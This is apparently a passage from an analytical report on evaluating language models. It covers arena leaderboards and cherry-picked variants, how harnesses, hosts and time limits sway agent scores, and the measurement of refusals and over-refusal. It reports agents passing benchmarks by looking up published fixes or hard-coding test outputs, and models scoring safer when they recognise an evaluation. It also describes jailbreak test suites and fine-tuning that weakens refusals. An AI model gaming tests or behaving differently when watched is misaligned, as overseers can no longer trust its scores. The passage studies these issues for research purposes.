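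LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and added the released version to the arena. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Later that month LMArena measured how much tone matters by having a Gemini model classify each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 63.7% of the time, about what a 100-point rating lead would predict, though the more cheerful models may also have been better. After LMArena added tone and emojis to its style adjustment, experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The coefficient for emojis was slightly negative, so cheerfulness probably helped Maverick more than emojis did.

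### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later in April, Singh and colleagues published a broader critique based on 2 million battles and 243 models. They counted 27 private Meta variants in the main arena shortly before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 in the arena's image section. Google had 10 private variants in the main arena, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could test many variants, release the best and leave the other scores unpublished. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.

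Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent simulated figures for the gain from testing several variants and publishing the best: about 100 points with 10 variants and about 50 points with 20. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena's estimate is plausible if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6.4 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equal variants should be rated about 14 points too high. New votes after release then gradually remove the excess.

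Real variants aren't equally good, though. If their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 will be about 40 points above the average, and new votes won't remove that lead because voters prefer that variant. Arena sees this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument is fair when the variants differ in general ability. When they differ mainly in how well they charm voters, as experimental Maverick seems to have done, the top-rated variant may be no more capable than the others.

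Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the intervals overlap, so the scores show no real difference. The experiment was meant to show that a developer free to publish the higher score can gain points by luck, in this case 17. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response didn't address this kind of cherry-picking. LMArena had said that it publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases, which doesn't help if the developer chose that model for its score.

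The two sides also disagreed about access to data, which matters because developers can train on the prompts their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%. Arena objected that the paper put the share for open models at 8.8%, when by Arena's account it was 40.9%. Most of this dispute is over which models count as open. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, which add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

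To find out what the data is worth, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of arena conversations. GPT-4o then compared its answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

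Singh and colleagues take this as evidence of overfitting to the arena. Arena answers that these win rates came from a judge model, not human voters. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and arena rankings, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for one trained specifically on this kind of data. MMLU is also not a good test of overfitting here, because training on real requests might make a model better at answering them without improving its knowledge of the academic subjects MMLU covers, such as chemistry. The experiment does show that the data is valuable, which is enough to make unequal access to it unfair.

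### The rules since 2025

Singh and colleagues made five requests. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, meets one of them in full:

| Request | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Private results go only to the developer |
| Limit the number of private variants | Several allowed, with no stated number |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
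| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Public list |

Other changes address lucky scores and misleading entries. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if the model was tested anonymously in the arena before release, until it gets enough new votes. Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires developers that launch a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If it differs, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Under this rule, Arena would have removed Meta's experimental version of Maverick. Developers may still privately test many versions with different personalities and release the one voters like best.

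A few points can move a model several places because the top scores are close. In the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, three Gemini 4 models led with 1527, 1520 and 1513 points, according to IT之家, and two points separated seventh place from tenth. The best of 27 equally good variants, with 3,000 votes each, would gain about 13 points by luck, enough to lift the seventh-placed model to third.

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 was the highest-placed Chinese model, in 22nd place with 1488 points. It trailed the leader by only 39 points, which means that voters would still prefer its answer to the leader's about 44% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, new that month, had the same 1503 points as Claude Opus 4.6, which entered the arena in February. Everyday prompts may no longer reveal much difference between the strongest models.

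### When similar judges train and test a model

Rufus-Air's score on Arena-Hard's creative writing rose from 38.6% to 53.0% in its last training stage, a gain of about 100 Elo points. GLM-4.5-Air scores 60.3%, about 50 Elo points higher than Rufus-Air's final score. The reward model used to train Rufus-Air and the judge used to test it are different models, but both may have learned to favour long, polished answers. If so, training Rufus-Air to produce such answers would raise its test score even if its stories got no better.

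The remaining gap suggests that Rufus-Air hadn't simply learned to satisfy any judge. Chang and colleagues also report 61.5% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, so two of the three rivals that they tested themselves scored higher than Rufus-Air. People could check the gain directly by comparing stories from before and after the stage without knowing which is which. If the 100-point gain reflects human taste, they should prefer the new story about 64% of the time. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 64% from 50%.

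Human feedback doesn't make a test fully independent of training if a related model processes the feedback. Chen and colleagues trained their reward model on evaluations written by one Qwen3.5 model. They tested the reward model's judgements on individual criteria against reference evaluations that another Qwen3.5 model had produced from human feedback. Some of the measured agreement could therefore come from tendencies that the two Qwen models share.

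Marin has gone further with LM-Marina, which Feuer describes as "an agent-run Chatbot Arena". Because it needs no visitors to vote, a small team can use it on checkpoints that it would never show to the public. Its ratings would reflect whatever preferences the agents share, and running more battles would only measure those preferences more precisely. Marin introduced it to look for weaknesses that its standard benchmarks might miss. This is a sensible use because a person can read the losing answers and decide whether a weakness is real.

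## Agent scores and comparisons between developers

An agent works on a task by running commands, editing files or searching the web, sometimes for hours. Its score depends on the whole system, not just the model. The agent harness supplies the prompts, the tools and the loop that calls the model again after each action. The commands run in a sandbox, which is an isolated computer. Serving software runs the model, a time or token limit stops the attempt, and a grader decides whether it succeeded. Lambert points out that people choose each of these parts and mostly don't document their choices, so two laboratories running the same benchmark can measure quite different things.

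### The harness

Harnesses affect scores most on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Lambert cites one game on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with one that researchers built by hand. On another game the model scored 0% either way, so the harness seems to have supplied a way of playing that suited only some games. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, therefore excluded such harnesses from its official scores and gave every model the same bare interface.

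OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the bare interface put its models at a disadvantage. It said the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh on each turn. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its ordinary service, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

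The scoring rule magnifies this kind of problem. For each level, the software divides a typical human's move count by the agent's and squares the result. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

OpenAI benefits from a setup that suits its models, but it didn't design these settings for the benchmark, and any customer can use them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet of ARC Prize accepted such settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now publishes scores from two harnesses. These are GPT-6 Astra's, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

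| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Every developer's model is tested under the same conditions, but the score depends heavily on how well the model takes notes. The second column better indicates what an OpenAI customer could get. Its 99.9% run was also cheaper, costing $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run.

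Harness effects are usually smaller than this. Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, lists two models both in their developers' own harnesses and in a shared one called Terminus 2:

| Model | Developer's own harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.5 is 0.3 points ahead in the first column and 2.2 points behind in the second. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so neither difference is strong evidence that one model is better. Both models score higher in their own developer's harness, probably because, as Lambert notes, leading developers train their models in their own harnesses. Even a shared harness may suit the way one model works better than another.

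The choice of harness affects scores more on some benchmarks than on others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex, two commercial harnesses, with METR's own plain ones, and found that the choice made little difference to the time horizon of either GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5. But in *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in an agent called Latch. METR's harnesses may already have had everything its tasks required, whereas biological data analysis may benefit more from specialised tools and instructions.

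No harness is best for every model. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tested a harness that Claude Opus 5.5 had written. Compared with Claude Code, it raised the average score of the open-weight model MiniMax M3 from 0.11 to 0.34, but lowered the scores of GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. The comparison used only five tasks, so the sizes of these changes are very uncertain.

### Serving the same weights

Anyone can host an open-weight model, and some hosts run it badly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports an engineer's test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open program for serving models. On about 4,000 requests, the model made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service but only 218 on vLLM.

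The engineer found three faults. The software left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. It converted empty messages into a data structure, which the chat template printed into the prompt. It also threw away tool calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the official format. After Moonshot corrected the model's chat template, valid calls rose to 1,007. The engineer also proposed changes to vLLM.

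The 99.9% success rate that Lambert gives after the fixes is the share of requests that completed without an error. Only 76% of the 1,325 tool calls that the model attempted were valid. Some of the invalid calls were to tools that weren't available for that request. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents the model from writing such calls, so the perfect official result didn't come from the weights alone.

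Moonshot later released a set of tests for companies that host its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that many reports of poor benchmark scores came from wrong sampling settings, and that differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts were widespread. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, or 240 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $480, which any serious host could afford.

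Hosts can make mistakes that their customers can't easily see. In a June 2026 talk, *LLM benchmarks in the time of agents*, Brand describes testing OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS through several hosts. One large cloud service ran the model at medium reasoning effort when high effort was requested. The company has since fixed this, but anyone who benchmarked the model there earlier would have underrated it.

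### Memory and time

The sandbox can change a score too. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model with different resource limits. When the sandbox stopped any attempt that exceeded the recommended amount, even briefly, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the limit reduced this to 2.1% without significantly changing the score, since most of the stopped attempts would have failed anyway.

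With no resource limit, the score was 6 points higher than under the strictest limit. At that point the extra resources were making the test easier. For example, on a statistics task some models begin by installing a large collection of standard software, which uses up a small sandbox's memory before they have written any code. A model that writes the mathematics from scratch doesn't have this problem. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times as much raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads below 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the setups are documented and match.

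Time limits can have a larger effect on scores. Lambert reports that GPT-5.2 gained 6 to 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2 when testers allowed three to five times as long. Brand adds that the model had scored lower with high reasoning effort than with low effort under the original limits because it ran out of time while thinking.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, measured this systematically by giving agents different fractions of the full time limit:

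| Share of the time limit | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| 1/32 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| 1/8 | 27.6 | 26.6 |
| 1/2 | 38.6 | 37.2 |
| All | 44.2 | 41.2 |

The last doubling still added 5.6 points for GPT-6 Astra, so it could probably score higher than 44.2. Under time limits, scores also depend on how fast the model is served, more for some agents than others. With the shorter limits, the typical GPT run spent 93 to 99% of its time waiting for the model to generate text, compared with 32 to 73% for Claude models. Serving the models on faster hardware would therefore help GPT more.

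A short time limit can make an agent look incapable of a task it could have finished with more time. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write new tasks at a required level of difficulty for another model. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180, although the two runs also differed in some smaller ways. The agent has to run the other model on each draft to find out how hard it is, then revise, which takes time even for a capable agent.

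Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives models eight hours for every task, and leading models now rarely run out of time. This removes one source of noise but doesn't control how many tokens they use. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, over three times the 6.5 billion that Opus 5 used. A score is hard to interpret without the time and tokens used to achieve it.

### Passing without doing the task

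An agent may produce the result the grader expects in a way the designers didn't intend. Some agents have found the published solution in the sandbox or on the web, and others have hard-coded the outputs the tests check for. Lambert reports that one open model looked up the later fix in the project's commit history in 24% of its SWE-bench attempts.

It is hard to say how much such behaviour adds to a score. Suppose a model passes 60% of its attempts, and in 24% of all attempts it both looked up the fix and passed. Without the lookups, its score could be anywhere from 36%, if it could have solved none of those tasks by itself, to 60%, if it could have solved all of them. Only a new run without access to the history can measure the difference.

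Developers now remove everything from the sandbox that the task doesn't need. They also run the tests in a second sandbox that the agent never touched, and some use another model to monitor runs for shortcuts, which is expensive when runs last hours. For their search benchmarks, Chang and colleagues blocked websites that could contain the answers. Brand warns that block lists tend to be incomplete because other sites copy the blocked material.

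Graders can also give wrong scores when the agent isn't exploiting them. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found implementation flaws in more than half of the agent benchmarks it reviewed, and 80% were published without any acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design. One customer-service benchmark, τ-bench, sometimes gave credit to an agent that did nothing.

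Scores from before and after a benchmark is repaired are not comparable. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and every model gained 6 to 12 points as a result, according to a post on X collected by backlist. That is as large as many advances between model generations. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether models must be run again, because the tasks or their resources changed, or saved attempts only need regrading, because the grader changed.

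### Scores from different sources

Rufus-Air's main results show how much can go wrong when scores from different sources share a table. Amazon's team ran four models itself and copied the scores of six others from technical reports and leaderboards. This is part of the comparison:

| Benchmark | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5 122B (copied) | GPT-OSS 120B (copied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
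| Tau2-Bench, retail | 85.3 | 80.7 | 86.4 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| BrowseComp | 37.1 | 22.7 | 35.2 | 63.8 | 41.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 50.6 | 59.2 | 72.0 | 62.4 |

Tau2-Bench tests customer service, with a second model playing the customer. Amazon used Claude Sonnet 5 as the customer, but the two copied retail scores come from reports that don't name the model they used. When Chang and colleagues changed the customer from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5, GLM-4.5-Air's score rose from 57.0 to 80.7. That 23.7-point rise is larger than Rufus-Air's 22.7-point lead over Qwen3.5, so an easier simulated customer could account for the entire lead.

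On BrowseComp, the search benchmark, Qwen3.5 leads Rufus-Air by almost 27 points. The two used different methods to manage a history too long for the model to read at once. Rufus-Air kept a scratchpad of findings, and its score fell 10.7 points when this was turned off. Qwen3.5 is probably better at searching, given the size of its lead, but these figures don't show by how much.

Scores can differ between sources even for the same model and benchmark. Chang and colleagues found three published AIME 2025 scores for Qwen3.5, ranging from 89.5 to 92.9. For GPT-OSS on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, they found a score of 58.3 in one report and 45.3 on the benchmark's leaderboard. The leaderboard's owner had since changed the judge model and 54 questions. Chang and colleagues list the source of every score they copied, which few developers do, and say the columns with copied scores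 are only reference points.

The four models that Amazon tested itself are easier to compare. GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 share Rufus-Air's base model, so differences among the three should come from post-training. But Amazon tested most agent skills in the harness it had used to train Rufus-Air, and that harness was new to the other models. This may explain some of Rufus-Air's 15-point lead over GLM-4.5-Air on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison would be fairer if an independent evaluator ran it in a harness that none of the developers had used for training.

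Readers of a press release usually know little about how its scores were produced. Lambert says that developers tune prompts for important benchmarks, don't disclose their formats and rarely use equal token budgets. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives more detail by listing the harness, number of attempts, memory and time limits, and budget of one million tokens per task. It also warns that the comparison with OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4 is inexact because that score came from a specialised harness.

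### The cost of checking

An outsider who doubts a score can repeat the test if they can afford it. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per attempt. But one run of a leading model on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829. Another project found that the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 between agent configurations.

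Lambert, citing Brand, says thorough runs of a modern agent suite cost more than $100,000. In the talk, Brand was describing one particularly demanding benchmark, MirrorCode, in which an agent rebuilds an existing program without seeing its code. A single task can take over 100 million tokens. But such costs are no longer unusual. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort in two harnesses, and the twelve runs had a total listed cost of about $359,000.

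Averaging ten runs to reduce noise is easy with a 30-problem mathematics test, but ten runs of GPT-6 Astra in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness at maximum effort would cost about $261,000.

Creating a benchmark is also expensive. Brand estimates that paying professionals to write and check the tasks now costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, which prices out most university researchers. Those who can afford large tests often depend on money from the companies they evaluate. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai (Zhipu) and SpaceX AI support Terminal-Bench's leaderboard experiments. Terminal-Bench handles its repairs in public, which makes favouritism easier to spot, but funding from other sources would be better.

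### How far open models lag behind

A widely quoted comparison between developers is how many months open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap using an index that the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days between the two releases.

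Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on this index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4. By December 3 no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Older releases had lags in a similar range at launch: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

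These lags are imprecise because the best closed score rises in steps, one release at a time. A small error in an open model's score can match the model to a different closed release and shift its lag by weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, for example, are only 14 points apart on the index, but their lags differ by 84 days. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models at these levels earlier, in which case the lag behind the best existing model is longer.

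Kimi K3's lag appears longer in Arena's human votes. In November it was still rated below Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Kimi K3 came out in July, so by this measure it was at least five months behind at launch, compared with 95 days on the index. Arena mostly reflects everyday requests, and Moonshot may have concentrated on the kinds of tasks the index tests.

Feuer estimates that Marin's Snowball model is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The comparison leaves out closed models and much larger open ones such as Kimi. The estimate rests on Marin's judgement that Snowball is about as good as GPT-OSS, which came out in August 2025, almost 15 months before Snowball. The statistical test behind that judgement was too weak to distinguish the two models, so it is uncertain whether August 2025 is the right date to count from.

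Marin's figure and Raschka's use different benchmarks and model sizes, so adding them wouldn't show how far fully open models trail closed ones. Marin also compared models after adjusting for the computation used in training. In that comparison, Snowball had the best average rank, but its lead over the second-ranked model wasn't significant, and Feuer calls the method immature. If the result holds up, Marin's lag comes mostly from having less computing power and is little evidence against its methods.

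### Do small gaps still matter?

Lambert argues that benchmark scores no longer help people choose between the leading models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with nearly equal scores, and people learned which they preferred by using them.

Later results support this. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) tested models in a shared harness, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra scored 87.27%. Even if that gap were real, Opus would complete only about one more task in every 270, which no user would notice. A slightly larger sandbox could also reverse the order.

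Models with equal scores can also differ in ways that users notice. Khan (2026), an engineer at the coding-agent company Cline, makes this point about GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the talk *Evals Are Broken, Use Them Anyway*. Alex Shaw, who works on Terminal-Bench, says in BenchTalks' *Building the benchmark factory* that a score of 80% suggests an agent that solves nearly everything, but that Claude Code still adds needless complexity and struggles to build on its own work. Tests usually check whether the program works at the end of one task, not how hard the next change will be, and Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks can't cover all of programming.

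However, Lambert's argument applies only to models with similar scores. In Amazon's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Rufus-Air solves 42.7% of the tasks and GLM-4.5-Air solves 24.7%. Even if familiarity with the harness accounts for a third of that 18-point difference, a user would probably notice the rest. Open-model developers also can't wait for months of customer experience before making most decisions, such as whether a new training stage helped.

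Broad measurements can also hold up when the evaluation setup changes. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR changed both its tasks and its evaluation software, then retested 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. Because those margins are wide, the result doesn't help separate two leading models, but it suggests that the long-term trend isn't an artefact of one setup.

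The usual alternative to benchmarks is to try a few favourite prompts. Brand objects that a model's drawing of a pelican, for example, shows very little about how well it does other work, and Khan also warns against replacing tests with impressions. Assessing how capable a model is at cyberattacks, or how far open models lag, requires a measurement that others can repeat.

There is little direct evidence that agent scores predict usefulness, and much of it is testimony from people who build agents or benchmarks. *AI Agents That Matter* warns that tests made for researchers can mislead companies, which must also consider the cost of each task when choosing a product. Brand suggests that records of real use that note whether each user was satisfied can be better than a fixed benchmark.

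A company without such records can run two agents on its own past jobs. With 50 jobs and success rates around 80%, a gap would have to be about 16 percentage points to be statistically significant, or somewhat less if the company compares the agents job by job. This test is too coarse to rank the leading agents, but it would also show how long each agent took, what it cost, and how much of its work someone had to redo.

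## Refusals and other safety behaviour

Most benchmarks reward a model for completing a task. Safety benchmarks include requests the model should decline, such as asking for help building a weapon, and requests that only sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program.

### Two error rates

Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Suppose four models each receive 100 requests of each kind (the numbers are invented):

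| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Score on all 200 | Score on harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Balanced | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Strict | 0% | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The first three models have the same overall score but would behave very differently in use. Testing models only on harmful requests is worse than using an overall score, because a model that refuses everything gets full marks.

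Ai2 summarized Tülu 3's safety as an average of six tests: HarmBench, XSTest, WildGuardTest, WildJailbreakTest, Do-Anything-Now and JailbreakTrigger. Several use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. XSTest also covers over-refusal, where a model refuses safe prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that 250 of XSTest's 450 prompts are safe. Olmo 3's main results also include a single safety average.

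Such averages can hide a lot of over-refusal. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used Ai2's public test software to average five safety scores, of which only XSTest includes harmless prompts. A model that refused everything would get 44% on XSTest and 100% on the other four, for an average of 89%. That is higher than any of the four models they tested scored after ordinary preference training. They sensibly report compliance with harmless requests separately.

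Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open-weight models more often remark that they are being evaluated, and that this inflates measured safety (cited in Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026, *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*).

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss covers disallowed requests and jailbreaks, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 includes attacks generated with an open testing tool. DeepSeek published a detailed safety evaluation of R1 in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights. DeepSeek tested the model with and without an external filter, and people who run the weights alone run it without the filter.

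### Training a model to refuse

Developers teach refusals mostly through examples. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) closely followed the recipe for Olmo 3 Instruct. About 150,000 of their 2.15 million supervised conversations were safety examples, as were 26,000 of their 270,000 preference pairs. The safety examples mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information or toxic text.

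The other 90% of the preference pairs can also change how often a model refuses. Delta learning, for example, assumes that a large model's answer is better than a small model's. If the large model complies with a harmful request and the small one declines, training on that pair encourages compliance.

### Goodfire's study of Olmo 3's preference data

Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, tried to predict what Olmo 3's preference data would teach a model before training on it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's supervised data, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as an apology or a table.

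They grouped the roughly 65,000 features into 814 clusters that tend to be active together, and most of the 260,000 preference pairs into 512 groups with similar content. For each pair and each cluster, they calculated

u = (features active in the chosen answer − features active in the rejected answer) / features in the cluster

Suppose a cluster of ten features relates to refusing, and one of them is active in the chosen answer and six in the rejected one. Then u = (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5. If u averages −0.4 among pairs about crime fiction and 0 elsewhere, the prediction is that training will make the model refuse less often when the topic is crime fiction.

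The team then ran DPO and compared the predictions with the actual changes in the model's answers. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation between clusters (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which predicts how answers to particular kinds of prompt will change, reached 0.58. The test prompts came from the preference data itself, so these figures don't show how well the method would predict behaviour on unfamiliar requests.

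One prediction was that refusals would weaken. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* traces part of this to pairs in which the prompt presents a harmful request as fiction, the chosen answer plays along and the rejected answer declines. Bhalla and colleagues tested two remedies on Olmo models:

| Model and training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
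| Olmo 3 7B, supervised only | 12.0% | 10.4% | 54.1 |
| With DPO | 13.2% | 2.0% | 62.9 |
| With DPO, 5% of pairs removed | 5.8% | 6.8% | 63.3 |
| With DPO, adjusted loss | 1.4% | 19.6% | 64.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, supervised only | 9.0% | 10.0% | 58.8 |
| With DPO | 14.3% | 0.0% | 69.8 |
| With DPO, 5% of pairs removed | 5.1% | 2.4% | 68.8 |
| With DPO, adjusted loss | 3.4% | 3.6% | 68.9 |

Ordinary DPO greatly improved general ability, measured by the average score on 17 sets of reasoning and mathematics problems. It also increased harmful responses, by 5.3 points in the larger model and 1.2 points in the smaller one. Over-refusal nearly disappeared in both. The models had become more willing to answer almost anything, which made them less safe but is also an improvement that many users would welcome.

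The team gave each answer a refusal score based on how the model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts. They then removed the 5% of pairs, about 13,000, in which the rejected answer's score exceeded the chosen answer's by the most. The 32-billion-parameter model then made fewer errors of both kinds than the supervised checkpoint and kept most of the gain in ability. This is the study's most convincing result because the team tried only one filter setting on that model. They tried three on the 7-billion-parameter model and reported the best, which makes the filter look slightly better than it is.

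The adjusted loss keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts:

L = −log σ(m + λ(s_chosen − s_rejected))

Here m is the usual DPO margin, s is the refusal score and λ is a negative number. Suppose λ is −2 and the chosen answer scores one unit lower than the rejected one. The added term is +2, so at the start of training, when m is 0, the pair's influence is 1 − σ(2) = 0.12 instead of the usual 0.5. If the chosen answer scores one unit higher, the influence is 0.88, so pairs that teach refusal have more influence. A stronger setting almost eliminated harmful responses in the smaller model, but the model refused nearly a fifth of harmless requests.

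The method also found behaviours that nobody had thought to test. When asked for resources on sensitive topics, the Llama model gave 37 non-existent links over 100 prompts before DPO and 412 afterwards. Removing 9,732 preference pairs whose chosen answers contained links reduced this only to 354. Another cluster consisted of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Removing those pairs didn't help, perhaps because the supervised data contained many more such stories.

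Finding a problem in the data is easier than fixing it. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that, in Olmo 3's supervised data, removing the examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour often worked less well than removing random ones, although refusal was an exception.

A separate study, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, supports the main finding about refusals. Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B Instruct rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. They too could predict the changes from the preference data, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual changes.

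With only the final weights, Goodfire could have measured Olmo's harmful responses but not found their cause. Because Ai2 also published the supervised checkpoint, the preference pairs and the training recipe, Goodfire could tell that the change happened during DPO, look for the pairs that might have caused it, and retrain the model without them. Ai2 presents the study as an argument for openness, and Goodfire sells software based on the method, so both have an interest in the result. But anyone with enough computing power can repeat the experiment.

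### When others modify the weights

Training a model for another purpose can unintentionally weaken its refusals. In Bhalla and colleagues' reproduction of Tülu 3 70B, preference training raised the rate of harmful responses from 7.4% to 19.7%. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* found that the DPO version of Olmo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that the supervised version had refused.

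Fine-tuning a model after release can also weaken its refusals. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became more likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with no harmful examples. One plausible reason is that such data consists almost entirely of helpful answers, so it trains the model to answer and rarely to decline.

A company that adapts an open model to handle insurance claims can't rely on the refusal rates in the release report and has to rerun the tests on its own version. The developer can help by publishing its test software, along with safety examples that the company can mix into its own training data.

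Refusals offer much less protection against someone who wants harmful answers and can deliberately train them away. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what such a person might achieve by training versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These versions performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. They were at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models.

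For open weights, this is more informative than a refusal rate because it measures what malicious users could do with the model. But the result can become outdated if someone later finds a better training method or connects the model to better tools, and OpenAI can't recall the weights.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering it from the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues did this in 2025, and their models still lacked the knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens about the filtered subject. However, the models could use such information if a prompt supplied it, so filtering alone doesn't protect against a user who has documents containing it.

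### Character and honesty

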